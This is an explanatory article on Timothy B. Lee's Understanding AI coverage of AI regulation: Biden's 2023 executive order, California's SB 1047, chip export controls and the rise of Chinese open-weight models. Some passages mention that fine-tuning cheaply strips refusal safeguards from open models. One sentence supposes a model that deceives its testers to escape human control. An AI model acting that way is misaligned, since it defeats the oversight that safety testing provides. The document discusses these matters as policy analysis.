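# Timothy B. Lee on AI regulation: SB 1047 and other policy coverage in Understanding AI

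## Lee's newsletter and Biden's 2023 executive order on AI

Timothy B. Lee is an American journalist who writes about artificial intelligence in Understanding AI, a newsletter he founded in 2023. He often writes about what the federal government and California have tried to require of companies that build AI, whether such rules can work, and whether it is too early to write them. He has covered President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the California bill SB 1047, US export controls on AI chips, and the debate over models that anyone can download.

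Before he covered AI policy, Lee was a staff writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, and then studied computer science under Ed Felten at Princeton, according to *About Me*. He earned his master's degree in 2010. He later wrote for Ars Technica, the Washington Post and Vox, and in 2021 he quit Ars to write newsletters full-time.

Lee wrote in *About Timothy B. Lee* that he turned to AI because ChatGPT surprised him more than self-driving cars or voice assistants had. He planned to write about one article a week, covering how the technology works, law and policy, jobs, business strategy and philosophical puzzles. He has no outside investors and wants readers to fund the newsletter entirely. In May 2026, the Understanding AI home page listed over 390,000 subscribers. Reason, a libertarian magazine to which Lee occasionally contributes, reviewed the newsletter warmly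 in *Understanding AI Helps Separate the Sci From the Fi*. The reviewer's main takeaway was that AI will be a "normal-ish" technology with normal-ish effects.

Understanding AI has a second writer, Kai Williams, a mathematics graduate who studied AI safety before becoming a journalist. Some of his funding comes from outside the newsletter. Lee wrote in the newsletter's *Welcome Kai!* that Williams was starting a nine-month fellowship from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, whose funders include groups that believe AI could threaten human existence. Lee relayed Tarbell's assurance that its fellows keep full control of their reporting, and added that he did not expect Williams to focus much on existential risk. Williams's articles carry his own byline, and his opinions are not evidence of Lee's.

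### Weights, FLOPs and red teams

The AI models at issue here are huge collections of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine what a model produces for a given input. Training sets those numbers. With a closed model, the developer keeps the weights private and lets others use the model only through its own service. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and modify the model, though the training data and code may stay private. The usual way to modify a model is fine-tuning, or further training of the finished model, which can add a skill or remove the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

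Regulators often single out the most powerful models by the amount of computing used to train them. This is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. By industry convention, multiplying two numbers and adding a third counts as two operations. A compute threshold is a total above which a rule applies. Training compute is a crude proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

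In red-team testing, which comes later, people try to make a model do harmful things, such as explain how to culture a pathogen, so that the developer finds the weaknesses before the public does.

### What the order required

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. An executive order is a president's instruction to federal agencies. It needs no vote in Congress, and a later president can cancel it. Lee published an explainer in Understanding AI the next day, titled *Joe Biden's ambitious plan to regulate AI, explained*. The order ran to more than 100 pages and touched on immigration, copyright, discrimination and many other topics. Lee thought the most significant part was a set of rules for foundation models, the large general-purpose models such as GPT-4 that can solve problems that did not appear in their training. He reported that these rules had four main triggers.

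| Who | Trigger | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of a foundation model | More than 10^26 operations in training | Run red-team tests and report the results, along with security measures |
| Developer of a model trained on biological sequence data | More than 10^23 operations in training | The same |
| Owner of a computing cluster | Internal networking above 100 Gbit/s and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second | Report the cluster |
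| US cloud provider | A foreign customer who appears to be training a large model | Identify the customer and report the training |

To put the threshold of 10^26 operations in context, Lee cited a rumor that training GPT-4 had taken roughly 20 trillion trillion operations (2 × 10^25), a fifth of that number. He expected the next generation of models from OpenAI and its rivals to exceed the threshold. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, and about 200 times lower than the rumored figure for GPT-4.

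The cluster figure is consistent with the others. A cluster that performs 10^20 operations per second needs a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to perform 10^26. Training would take longer in practice because clusters run below their theoretical maximum, but the government would in effect have had a list of places where someone could build a reportable model within weeks or months.

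The phrase "mandatory red-team testing" in Lee's subheading went further than the legal text. *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as published in the Federal Register, required companies to report the results of a model's red-team tests, based on guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write. Until NIST wrote it, companies had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a few named dangers, including biological weapons and software exploits. Read literally, a company that had tested nothing had no results to report. The drafters may well have assumed that every large developer would test, and Lee's reading is a natural one, but the duty they wrote down was to report. Lee's summary also implied that the cloud rules were closer to taking effect than they were. Biden directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations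 within 90 days, and proposed regulations are not binding.

### Lee's view of the threshold and the emergency powers

Lee called the 10^26 figure arbitrary but did not much mind. Biden had told Commerce to replace it with better criteria and keep them up to date, which Lee thought made sense because better algorithms would eventually let developers beat GPT-4 with far less computing. He also pointed out that computing power was growing exponentially, so a high threshold in 2023 might be low in five or ten years. Cheaper computing pushes more ordinary models over a fixed threshold, while better algorithms let capable models stay under it.

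Lee expected little to happen at first. As far as he could tell, no released model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the companies most likely to exceed that threshold had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models before release. He thought the order mattered to Understanding AI's readers because of the precedent it set, since officials could easily widen the legal framework once it existed and had survived in court.

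Lee also had doubts about the tests. He thought the chatbots of 2023 mostly summarized facts from the open web, which a determined terrorist could find with a search engine, though future systems might be more dangerous, especially in biology. He also thought a model capable of deceiving people to escape human control might also deceive its testers. He was more enthusiastic about the executive order's plans to screen orders at biology labs and protect critical infrastructure.

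The order's legal basis bothered Lee more. Congress had passed no AI law for Biden to enforce, so the White House relied on the Defense Production Act and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which give presidents broad powers in a war or other crisis. Lee wrote that it was "not obvious" that the invention of large language models counted as such an emergency. He conceded that stretching these laws had become normal. Donald Trump had used the Defense Production Act to get masks and ventilators made in 2020, and Biden had used it for baby formula. Lee would still have preferred Congress to take more of the initiative, since its job is to write laws and decide how to spend money. But he also thought Congress was too dysfunctional to pass an AI law before 2025, which would explain why Biden acted without it.

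The government's case was somewhat stronger than Lee allowed, because it did not depend on calling language models an emergency. The Commerce Department later explained its reasoning in a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), citing a clause of the Defense Production Act that lets the president demand information for studies of the country's industrial base. The department argued that military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly depend on AI, so the government needs to know who is building the largest models and how safe they are. For the cloud rules, Biden invoked a national emergency over malicious cyber activity that had been in force since April 2015. Turning an industrial survey into a permanent system of safety reports is still a stretch, so Lee's preference for a statute is still reasonable.

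Lee worried that the cloud rules would expand. The duty did not seem to be limited to large providers, so many American companies might have to start monitoring their foreign customers. Once they had built systems to do that, he wrote, the government "might be very tempted" to demand reports on matters unrelated to AI. The text of the order partly supports his concern. It called for rules requiring foreign resellers of American cloud services to verify every foreign account holder, whether or not that person trained AI, and to keep records of payment details and internet addresses. But a notice from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security traces the customer checks to a January 2021 executive order about hackers who rent American servers. Biden's order extended those checks to AI training, which is the kind of expansion Lee feared, except that AI was the later addition.

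### Who must test a modified model

Lee saw the order's treatment of open-weight models as its biggest gap. The rules assumed that one company would train a model, test it, file the reports and guard the weights. But Lee pointed out that a thriving community of developers publishes its weights for anyone to use. None of their models was large enough in 2023 to trigger the rules, but some would be in a few years, and Lee could not tell whether their developers would be allowed to release them.

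If the order covered models that anyone can download, it might also require a person who fine-tunes a model above the threshold for a new purpose and puts it online to run a new red-team test and report the results. Lee argued that this requirement would place a huge burden on small companies and overwhelm the government with paperwork. Without it, a malicious actor could easily get around the rules by modifying a model that somebody else had already tested and reporting nothing. Lee did not say which option he would choose.

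The order's wording leaned toward the heavy burden. Its threshold covered any model "trained using" more than 10^26 operations, and a fine-tuned copy's total includes all the computing used to train the original. If a startup used 10^21 operations to fine-tune an open-weight model trained with 2 × 10^26, it would contribute only about one part in 200,000 of the total, but its model would still exceed the threshold.

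Commerce took the opposite approach in the detailed rules it drafted in September 2024. *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), archived in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws and policies, required anyone who conducted a training run of more than 10^26 operations to report it, and counted fine-tuning as training. The imaginary startup's run is a hundred-thousandth of that size, so the startup would have had nothing to report. The draft would have spared small firms and left open the loophole Lee described, because it had no provision for adding a new run to earlier ones.

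The loophole may be narrower than it looks. The original developer would still have had to report, and the definition of a covered model included models that someone "could easily" modify to do dangerous things, even if they were released with safeguards. The Commerce Department could therefore have asked the developer what dangerous abilities fine-tuning might bring out. This would have helped with dangers the developer thought to look for, but not with an ability someone added a year later.

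Biden put off deciding whether developers should be free to publish such weights at all. He ordered Commerce to consult companies, academics and the public and then send him recommendations, a step that Lee's explainer left out. *What's in Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence?* (Dougall and Ostrowski, 2024) describes the order as recognizing that open release can help research and innovation but also lets users remove a model's safeguards.

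### From survey to revocation

The reporting system started on January 26, 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning large models. Three days later, Commerce proposed its rule on foreign cloud customers, which AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024) still listed as unfinished in March 2025. The September 2024 draft would have made the survey permanent. Companies would have had to tell BIS each quarter about any training run above 10^26 operations planned for the next six months, then answer its questions within 30 days.

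BIS's estimates support Lee's prediction that the order would have little immediate effect. In the Federal Register, nearly a year after Biden signed the order, the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them rich technology firms, and said that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Lee's warning that officials could easily widen the rules was only partly tested. BIS left the general threshold for models unchanged. For clusters, it proposed raising the networking threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would have exempted some, but it also dropped the condition that the machines be in a single data center, which could have covered others.

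Trump revoked Biden's order, along with many others, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office (Federal Register, 2025). Three days later he signed a second order, which directed officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind anything that stood in the way of American dominance in AI (Federal Register, 2025). The revocation halted the proposed rules and the requirement to submit safety-test results, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Many of the reports and recommendations Biden had asked for were already complete, and those were likely to stay in place unless agencies replaced them.

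Lee had thought the courts might have to decide whether Biden had the authority to do all this, but the president elected in 2024 revoked the order before they did. That is a practical argument for Lee's preference for action by Congress, because a president can revoke an executive order alone but can't repeal a statute.

California legislators had used the same 10^26 figure in SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, while Biden's order was still in force. In June 2026, Trump issued a new order on powerful models, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026). By then, models such as Anthropic's Mythos were exposing serious software flaws, and the automated discovery of vulnerabilities, one of the dangers in Biden's definition, had become a pressing concern for Trump's White House. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring models' cyber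 abilities and deciding which models to treat as "covered". Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that testing before release is voluntary, with a 30-day window, and that the order disclaims any mandatory licensing. Trump had canceled a stricter version the month before, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness.

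## SB 1047 and the release of large open-weight models

The biggest gap Lee found in Biden's order was that it did not specify who is responsible for a model after someone else modifies it. A California bill, SB 1047, proposed to make the original developer responsible for nearly every modified copy. In July 2024, Lee argued in *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* that this could discourage Meta from publishing the weights of its largest models.

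Lee spent a week talking to the bill's supporters and critics. Some of his reporting came from an event at the San Francisco headquarters of Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, where the bill's author, state senator Scott Wiener, faced a skeptical crowd. Wiener told the audience that he supported open source and did not want to shut it down. Andrew Ng, a machine learning pioneer who spoke next, said he would struggle to know what he had to do to comply. Lina Khan, who then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, said open-weight models help small companies bring their ideas to market, though Lee did not quote her on the bill itself.

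The state Senate had passed SB 1047 in May by 32 votes to 1. Lee's sources gave it a good chance in the Assembly, and he thought the opponents' best hope was a veto by Governor Gavin Newsom. He also warned that some critics were attacking provisions that Wiener had already removed.

### The bill in July 2024

SB 1047 applied to a model only if its training used more than 10^26 FLOPs, the figure in Biden's order, and if that much computing cost more than $100 million. The developer of such a "covered" model would have had to guard it against theft, be able to shut down the copies it controlled, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to provide "reasonable assurance" that the model would not pose an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a critical harm. The bill listed four kinds of critical harm:

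- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same toll from a model acting with limited human oversight
- other harms to public safety of comparable severity

California's attorney general could sue a company that broke these rules. Lee reported that a fine could reach 10 percent of what the company had spent on training and the state could also seek punitive damages. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, analyzing a slightly earlier version of the bill in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), gave a maximum of 30 percent for repeat violations.

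### Why Meta might keep its weights private

Meta had released the Llama 3.1 family of models two days before the Y Combinator event. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, was by far the most powerful open-weight model yet, though Lee judged it a bit weaker than the best closed models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that open release would spread AI's benefits and keep power from being concentrated in a few companies. He also had a business reason, since Meta had saved billions of dollars through earlier open projects.

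Training the 405-billion-parameter model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, or 38 percent of SB 1047's compute threshold, so the bill would not have covered it. A successor trained with about 2.7 times as much computing would have passed the threshold, and Lee found it easy to imagine Meta's next generation of models passing it.

Lee noted that SB 1047 extended a developer's duties to derivative models, including those that strangers made by fine-tuning the original. Meta had trained Llama to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, scams and bombs, but researchers had shown that fine-tuning easily removes such safeguards. Lee reasoned that Meta probably could not stop someone from downloading the weights and doing this, so it might have to vouch for copies it had never seen. The only way to comply might be to keep the weights private.

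Lee argued that nobody knew which risks a court would consider reasonable, not that a court would punish Meta. If one plausible reading of a law exposes a company to millions of dollars in liability, a good lawyer will advise it to be cautious. The argument depends only on an ambiguous law and a cautious company, so it is harder to refute than the cruder claim that SB 1047 banned open-weight models.

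Analysts for the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection shared part of this worry, although they strongly favored the bill. Under the June text, a company that fine-tuned a covered model took over responsibility for it only after using 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, nearly a third of the computing that made a model covered. The analysts compared this with leaked figures for GPT-4, whose training reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, or small chunks of text. OpenAI had said that its models start to behave differently after fine-tuning on roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one for every 65 million in GPT-4's training. The analysts wrote that it was "not clear" a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of modifications. They proposed letting regulators adjust the threshold starting in 2027.

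### Trucks, cyberattacks and existential risk

Some supporters accepted that the bill might stop releases. Lee quoted Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a popular AI newsletter, as saying that if SB 1047 stopped a company, the company should have been stopped.

Lee agreed that if large models threaten humanity's existence, they require strict regulation and nobody should make them freely available. He attributed the bill's strictness to people who believe they do. Its most important co-sponsor was the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, headed by the computer scientist Dan Hendrycks, who believed there was an 80 percent chance that powerful AI would pose an existential risk in the coming years. Lee thought that if large models do not pose such a risk, SB 1047 "seems like overkill", because startups, academics and people who run models on their own devices would lose something valuable.

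Lee compared models to trucks to show what was wrong with strict rules for ordinary risks. Anyone can turn a truck into a bomb by filling it with fertilizer and diesel fuel. If truck makers had to certify that nobody would use their trucks for critical harms, they might be unable to comply, but Lee argued that it would be crazy to ban trucks for that reason.

He also applied the comparison to hacking. He thought it very plausible that people would use future models in cyberattacks, and that one such attack might cause more than $500 million in damage. But defenders could use the same models to find weaknesses in their own systems, which might make the internet safer overall. Lee could not tell whether the bill would let Meta defend itself by pointing to such benefits.

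The truck analogy overstates what the bill demanded. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) points out that "reasonable assurance" explicitly did not mean full or even practical certainty. Under that standard, a truck maker would not have to promise that no customer would ever build a bomb.

Lee's point about benefits is much stronger for software security than for biological weapons. A model that finds security flaws is useful both to attackers and to the people who fix them, but Lee offered no similar argument about biological weapons, and in 2023 he had singled out biology as a field where future models might be more dangerous. His division of risks into existential and "garden-variety" ones also leaves out many risks in between. A model that helped someone kill 10,000 people would not threaten humanity's existence, but it would be reasonable to regulate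 its release more strictly than the sale of trucks.

### The August amendments

On August 15, Wiener announced amendments that changed several of the provisions Lee had criticized. The amendments appear in the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024).

| | Before the August amendments | Final bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for developers | Reasonable assurance | Reasonable care |
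| Fines on developers for unsafe practices | Possible before any harm | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
| When a fine-tuner becomes responsible | At 3 × 10^25 FLOPs | At 3 × 10^25 FLOPs, if they cost over $10 million |
| Model's link to the harm | "Caused or enabled" | "Caused or materially enabled" |

The new standard, reasonable care, partly addressed Lee's question about benefits. It is the ordinary test in negligence law, and it requires a developer to take the care that a reasonable person would take in its position. Mowshowitz wrote in *Guide to SB 1047* that this standard "absolutely does balance costs versus benefits". On that view, Meta could have argued that a model's value to defenders outweighed its value to attackers.

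The bill's text was less reassuring for Meta. It listed four factors for judging whether a developer had taken reasonable care, all concerning the developer's safety work, such as the quality of its protocol and how well it had investigated the risks. The list was not conclusive, so a judge could also have considered the model's potential benefits, but a cautious lawyer would not have relied on that.

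The final bill also kept a separate ban on releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative would cause a critical harm. As worded, the ban depended on the risk, not on how much care the developer had taken. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, a guide from the bill's backers, explains an unreasonable risk as one that "a reasonable person would not find reasonable", which would have given Meta's lawyers little guidance.

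The amended bill required a closer link between a model and the harm, which answered more of the objection based on the truck analogy. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that a developer would not be liable for a criminal's modified version of its model if the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. Mowshowitz likewise dismissed comparisons with everyday programming tools, because the bill covered only harms that an attacker could not have caused by other means. A truck maker would easily avoid liability under this test, because a bomber who couldn't get one truck could get another.

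A future Llama model might not have passed the new test, which would have protected Meta if the model added little to what attackers already had. Lee was worried about the most powerful open-weight models, which are the most likely to add something. A covered model cost more than $100 million to train, so few criminals could have built their own. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but this exclusion didn't cover information available only from another covered model.

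The $10 million rule did more for companies that modify models than for companies that release them. Calvin presented it as a protection for the open-source ecosystem, and it did guarantee that anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning would have no duties as a developer. But Mowshowitz confirmed that the original developer would still be responsible for the modified model. Lee estimated that 10^26 FLOPs cost about $100 million, so reaching the older limit of 3 × 10^25 FLOPs would have cost about $30 million, and the new rule would have made no difference at first. Once computing became more than three times cheaper, the rule would have left Meta responsible for some large modifications that the July text would have assigned to others.

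The drafters also muddled the definition of a derivative model. Read literally, the California Legislature's final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. According to Brookings, committed people could strip the safeguards from leading open-weight models in 45 minutes for less than $2.50, so a literal reading would have excluded the copies Lee was worried about. Mowshowitz did not read the bill that way, and other clauses required developers to test for dangers from later modification. Meta could have argued for the literal reading in court, but it would have been rash to rely on it when releasing a model.

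Many open-source advocates also feared that the bill required a "kill switch" for every copy of a model, and the Stanford researcher Fei-Fei Li argued that this would destroy open-source AI. Lee described the shutdown requirement as applying only to copies the developer controlled. Brookings acknowledged that the earlier wording was ambiguous, and the final amendments confirmed Lee's reading.

The final text of SB 1047 also required developers to take reasonable care that derivative models did not cause critical harms, whoever ran them. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes developers' liability more narrowly, as covering harm from models "they directly control".

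So Lee's main objection still applied after the amendments, though less strongly, and two of his opponents conceded this. Brookings accepted that the bill would make open release harder if a jury found that publishing a dangerous model without restrictions was careless. Mowshowitz agreed that the bill might hold back open-weight models in particular, but only to the extent that they were more dangerous. He thought that if Meta could not release a model without negligently risking a catastrophe, it needed a new business model.

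Both also argued that the bill changed less than Lee feared, because existing law already let victims sue a negligent developer. This is the best reply to him. If Meta's lawyers accepted that liability when they approved Llama 3.1, a bill that used the same standard should not have worried them much more. But the bill would have given the attorney general clear authority to sue and required Meta to keep written assessments of what its models could do. Even if the legal standard had not changed, a lawyer would worry that after a disaster a prosecutor could show a jury Meta's own warning that fine-tuning removes the safeguards.

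Some members of Congress were not satisfied either. In an August 19 letter to the Assembly's speaker, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) welcomed the added flexibility and clarity but saw "substantial problems" in the bill's basic design.

### Could the bill have become toothless?

Lee's second argument was that SB 1047 might cover no models. The version the Senate passed in May applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOPs and to any model that could perform as well as such a model from 2024. That second clause would have covered more models as algorithms improved. Wiener removed it in the Assembly and added the requirement that training use more than $100 million worth of computing.

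The change made little difference in July 2024, because 10^26 FLOPs cost roughly $100 million. But computing gets cheaper every year. If the price fell by 90%, a developer could use up to 10^27 FLOPs without being covered. Developers were also learning to do more with the same budget, and their new mid-sized models were beating the largest models of the previous generation. Lee thought AI companies might never want to spend more than $100 million on training a model.

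He wrote that fans of open-weight models would welcome this, but that it would be a failure for people who fear powerful AI, since a model's danger depends on its capabilities rather than its cost.

Nobody really disputed the mechanism. Mowshowitz was very confident that 10^26 FLOPs would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, after which the dollar threshold would determine which models were covered. Regulators could change the FLOP threshold but not the dollar threshold. The Assembly committee's analysts acknowledged that the legislature might have to pass another law if cheaper models became dangerous. The August amendments did not address this problem.

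But the weakness Lee identified was partly deliberate. According to Brookings, the cost requirement was meant to let smaller companies benefit from cheaper computing without coming under the law. Supporters also had reason to expect the law to keep covering the most powerful models. Many of them agreed with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who projected that training clusters would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by the end of the decade.

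Lee complained both that the bill was too strict and that it might have no effect. These complaints are consistent because they assume different training costs. If the best models still cost less than $100 million to train, the law would do nothing. If they became extremely expensive, even Zuckerberg might not be able to afford to give them away, with or without SB 1047. Lee saw a good chance that training would cost more than $100 million but Meta could still afford to publish its weights. In that case, he predicted, the law could split the market into strong closed models and much weaker open-weight ones. SB 1047 never took effect, so the later performance of open-weight models cannot confirm or refute his prediction.

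### Newsom's veto

The Assembly passed the final bill on August 28, 2024, and the Senate passed it a day later. Governor Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Lee had been right that a veto was the opponents' best chance, but Newsom's reasons were mostly different from Lee's.

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, never mentioned open-weight models. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

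The first objection resembles Lee's "toothless" argument, because both men doubted that the cost of training a model was a good guide to its danger. But the obvious way to address Newsom's complaint is to regulate smaller models too, which could have put more open-weight models under the law. His second objection conflicts with Lee's main concern in a different way. Rules about particular uses would suit Meta, which would no longer be responsible for every copy of its models. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz argued that such rules come too late, because nobody can enforce them on users once a developer has built an unsafe system.

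Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if Congress did not act. But he wanted any such approach to be based on evidence about what AI systems could do. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), Newsom then convened a group of experts whose June 2025 report shaped Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which was narrower and relied on disclosure.

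## Chip export controls and open-weight models since DeepSeek

When Lee wrote about SB 1047 in July 2024, Meta made the most powerful open-weight model. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI had announced its first model of this kind only four months earlier. DeepSeek's app briefly overtook ChatGPT in Apple's App Store, and the stock of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell almost 20 percent, as Williams recounted in *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

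R1 renewed an argument about export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad, chiefly to China. That month, on the podcast AI Summer, Lee and his co-host, Dean Ball, interviewed Lennart Heim of the RAND Corporation about a Biden plan to regulate the spread of AI chips and models around the world. On January 29, the two hosts discussed R1 and the controls. No article was found in which Lee argues for or against the controls. One guest, the economist Sam Hammond, wanted them tighter, according to AI Summer's summary of his interview, but that isn't evidence of Lee's opinion.

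### How the chip controls changed

The controls require a license from the Commerce Department to export chips above a set level of performance. The first version, from October 2022, still let Nvidia sell China chips with slower connections between them, until the department closed that gap a year later. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says the controls took real effect only in October 2023 and notes that DeepSeek bought most of its chips while the sales were still legal. DeepSeek's R1 model was therefore weak evidence that the controls had failed.

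Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20. The Trump administration restricted it in April 2025, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge for lost sales, according to Fortune (2025). Trump later let Nvidia sell the H20 for a 15 percent fee. Analysts examined this reversal in detail in a ChinaTalk podcast reposted by the investment firm a16z. The administration argued that a fixed limit would give Huawei the Chinese market once Huawei could match it. Rhodium Group, a research firm, pointed out that this logic would also justify selling better chips each time Huawei improved.

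In December 2025, Trump agreed to sales to China of the H200, a chip about six times as powerful as the H20. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) concluded that these sales would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term.

Chinese developers could also get around the controls by renting American chips in other countries' data centers. BIS (2026) issued a rule against this in November, and it took effect on November 19. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It did not end H200 sales, and smuggling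 is a separate problem. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, on the order of a million, have reached China.

Supporters of the controls argue that China is weakest in computing power. CFR's *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* calls the controls the only American tool that can slow China's AI development and credits them with helping US firms build a seven-month lead. Anthropic and other supporters add that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, which would make a lead in computing decisive. On this view, the United States can risk slowing its own labs for safety's sake only if something also slows China's.

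Opponents reply that limiting the supply of chips pushes Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made this argument the week after R1 came out, and warned that broad controls would reduce American companies' sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argues that tighter controls would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry, and that continued sales would keep China dependent on American hardware.

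Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, projects how much more computing the United States would have in 2030 than Chinese firms could use. The table gives these projections as multiples.

| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with China, including rented computing | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement, with H200 licenses withdrawn | 17 times | 5 times |

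Strict controls widen the gap in both columns, but they widen it much more if China struggles to make its own chips. Huang's argument is strongest if the controls themselves move China from the first column to the second. In that case, strict enforcement would leave the United States with the same fivefold lead it could have had by selling chips to China.

### Williams's guide to open-weight models

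By the end of 2025, Chinese companies dominated open-weight AI despite their shortage of chips. In a guide for Understanding AI that December, Williams wrote that OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others had released open-weight models that year, but none were as good as the best Chinese ones. He used Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmarks, as a rough measure of quality.

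| Model | Developer | Parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI (China) | 1 trillion | 67 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek (China) | 685 billion | 66 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 120 billion | 61 |
| Qwen3 235B | Alibaba (China) | 235 billion | 57 |
| GLM 4.6 | Z.AI (China) | 357 billion | 56 |
| Olmo 3 32B Think | Allen Institute for AI (US) | 32 billion | 36 |

OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came within six points of Kimi with about an eighth of the parameters, so the American position was better than the ranking suggests. But gpt-oss-120b was good at a narrower range of things. It correctly answered only 16.8 percent of the questions on SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, compared with 50 percent for OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1. Williams also described Olmo as not far behind Alibaba's Qwen models, which was somewhat generous given that a Qwen model of the same size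 scored 52.

Many American companies will not use Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said his company relied heavily on Qwen because it was fast and cheap, but several people told Williams that their organizations could not use Chinese models for branding or compliance reasons. Running a model on a company's own computers keeps its data away from the developer, but without the training data, nobody can check whether someone has tampered with what the model produces. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks the Chinese models are probably safe but that people vastly underestimate how many companies have to avoid them. Lambert has an interest in this point because he is campaigning for more American open-weight models and his institute makes Olmo, but Williams's interviews support it.

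The guide also explains why a company with few chips would give its models away. A product director at Z.AI said Western customers would not try its models through a Chinese service, so it had to publish the weights to win them over. Z.AI gets perhaps 5 or 10 percent of the business built on its GLM models. Williams thought Z.AI might go back to closed models if its incentives changed. Alibaba already kept its largest model, Qwen3-Max, closed.

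### The two-tier forecast without SB 1047

Some of the split that Lee had predicted, between strong closed models and much weaker open-weight ones, happened without SB 1047.

Meta lost its lead in open-weight AI even though no California law stopped it from releasing models. *Open Language Models*, a Harvard lecture by Lambert (2026), includes a timeline of the key open-weight releases through August 2026. Meta's last entry is Llama 3.1, the model Lee was writing about. Ten of the eleven later entries are Chinese, and gpt-oss is the exception. The timeline lists only milestones and omits the weaker Llama 4 models that Meta published in April 2025, so it shows that Meta lost its lead, not that it stopped releasing weights. Other American labs generally keep their most capable models private, as Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* notes. They had commercial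 reasons to do so long before legislation gave them a legal reason.

But open-weight models did not become much weaker, because Chinese companies released strong ones. According to Willison (2026), Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026, with 2.8 trillion parameters, about seven times as many as the largest Llama 3.1, and promised to publish the weights by July 27. It published them on time. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, Lambert ranked the model third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. He wrote that Chinese labs have far less computing power than American ones but can put a larger share of it into training because people in China adopted AI later.

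Researchers have since measured the gap in several ways:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reported in September that the four highest-scoring models on the Intelligence Index were closed and the next four open-weight. The best open-weight model was three points behind the leader and cost 60 percent as much.
- Mozilla, which campaigns for open-source software, also used data from METR, a group that rates models by how long their tasks would take a person. It found open-weight models about 4.4 months behind, which means that closed models could handle tasks about 1.7 times as long.
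- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since closed models had first reached the same scores. On December 3, Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

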